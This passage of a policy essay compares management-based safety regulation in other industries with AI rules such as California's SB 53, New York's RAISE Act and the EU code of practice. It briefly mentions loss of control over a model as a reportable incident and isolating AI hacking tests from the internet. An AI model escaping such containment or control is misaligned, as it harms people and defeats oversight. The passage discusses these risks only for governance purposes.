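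The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Lori Bennear (2007) studied laws in 14 American states that required factories to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry them out. Factories under these laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than comparable factories elsewhere, but the benefit lasted only about six years. By then, the factories may have made the easy improvements, or writing the plan may have become routine.

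It is harder to show that management-based rules prevent major accidents. The Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, was covered by an American rule that had required such plants since 1992 to analyse their hazards, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses. But the regulator had carried out very few in-depth inspections, and none at refineries in the decade before the explosion. In 2018, a National Academies committee reviewing this kind of regulation in high-hazard industries found that serious accidents were too rare to show clearly how well it worked.

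A company can also produce excellent paperwork while changing very little. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft less than two years earlier, but it missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the manufacturer had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

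An AI company could make the same mistake if it decided to release a model and then asked its staff to write the safety case. Whether the safety case comes before the decision matters more than how long it is. A reviewer can ask whether any safety case has ever delayed or stopped a release, and what evidence would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

Management rules also depend on trust within the company. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) studied Australian mines where the parent company had set up good safety systems, and found that where workers distrusted managers, people often filled in the forms without taking them seriously. The dismissals at OpenAI could have a similar effect if employees came to believe that speaking openly about safety was dangerous.

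California's SB 53 is largely a management-based law. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, and make sure their staff follow the framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. This gives some legal force to documents such as Anthropic's scaling policy, but developers can still revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

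SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to give them monthly updates on how it is handling their reports. Employees at Boeing often never learned what happened to their reports. The law does not require an independent audit, though an earlier version of the bill did. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore fall outside that part of the definition.

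New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses culture more directly. Companies that sign it promise to maintain a "healthy risk culture", and the code suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Similar surveys have predicted injuries in other industries, though only moderately well. They would be less reliable if employees knew that a poor score could get their company into trouble.

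Coglianese and Crum are probably right that fixed limits cannot control AI in general, but some would still be useful. A regulator could require every company to disconnect its hacking tests from the internet and to prove it has done so before each test. An inspector could check this in a few minutes without knowing anything about the company's culture. The inspector would need internal messages, private interviews and repeated visits to find out whether managers stop a test when an employee is worried about it.
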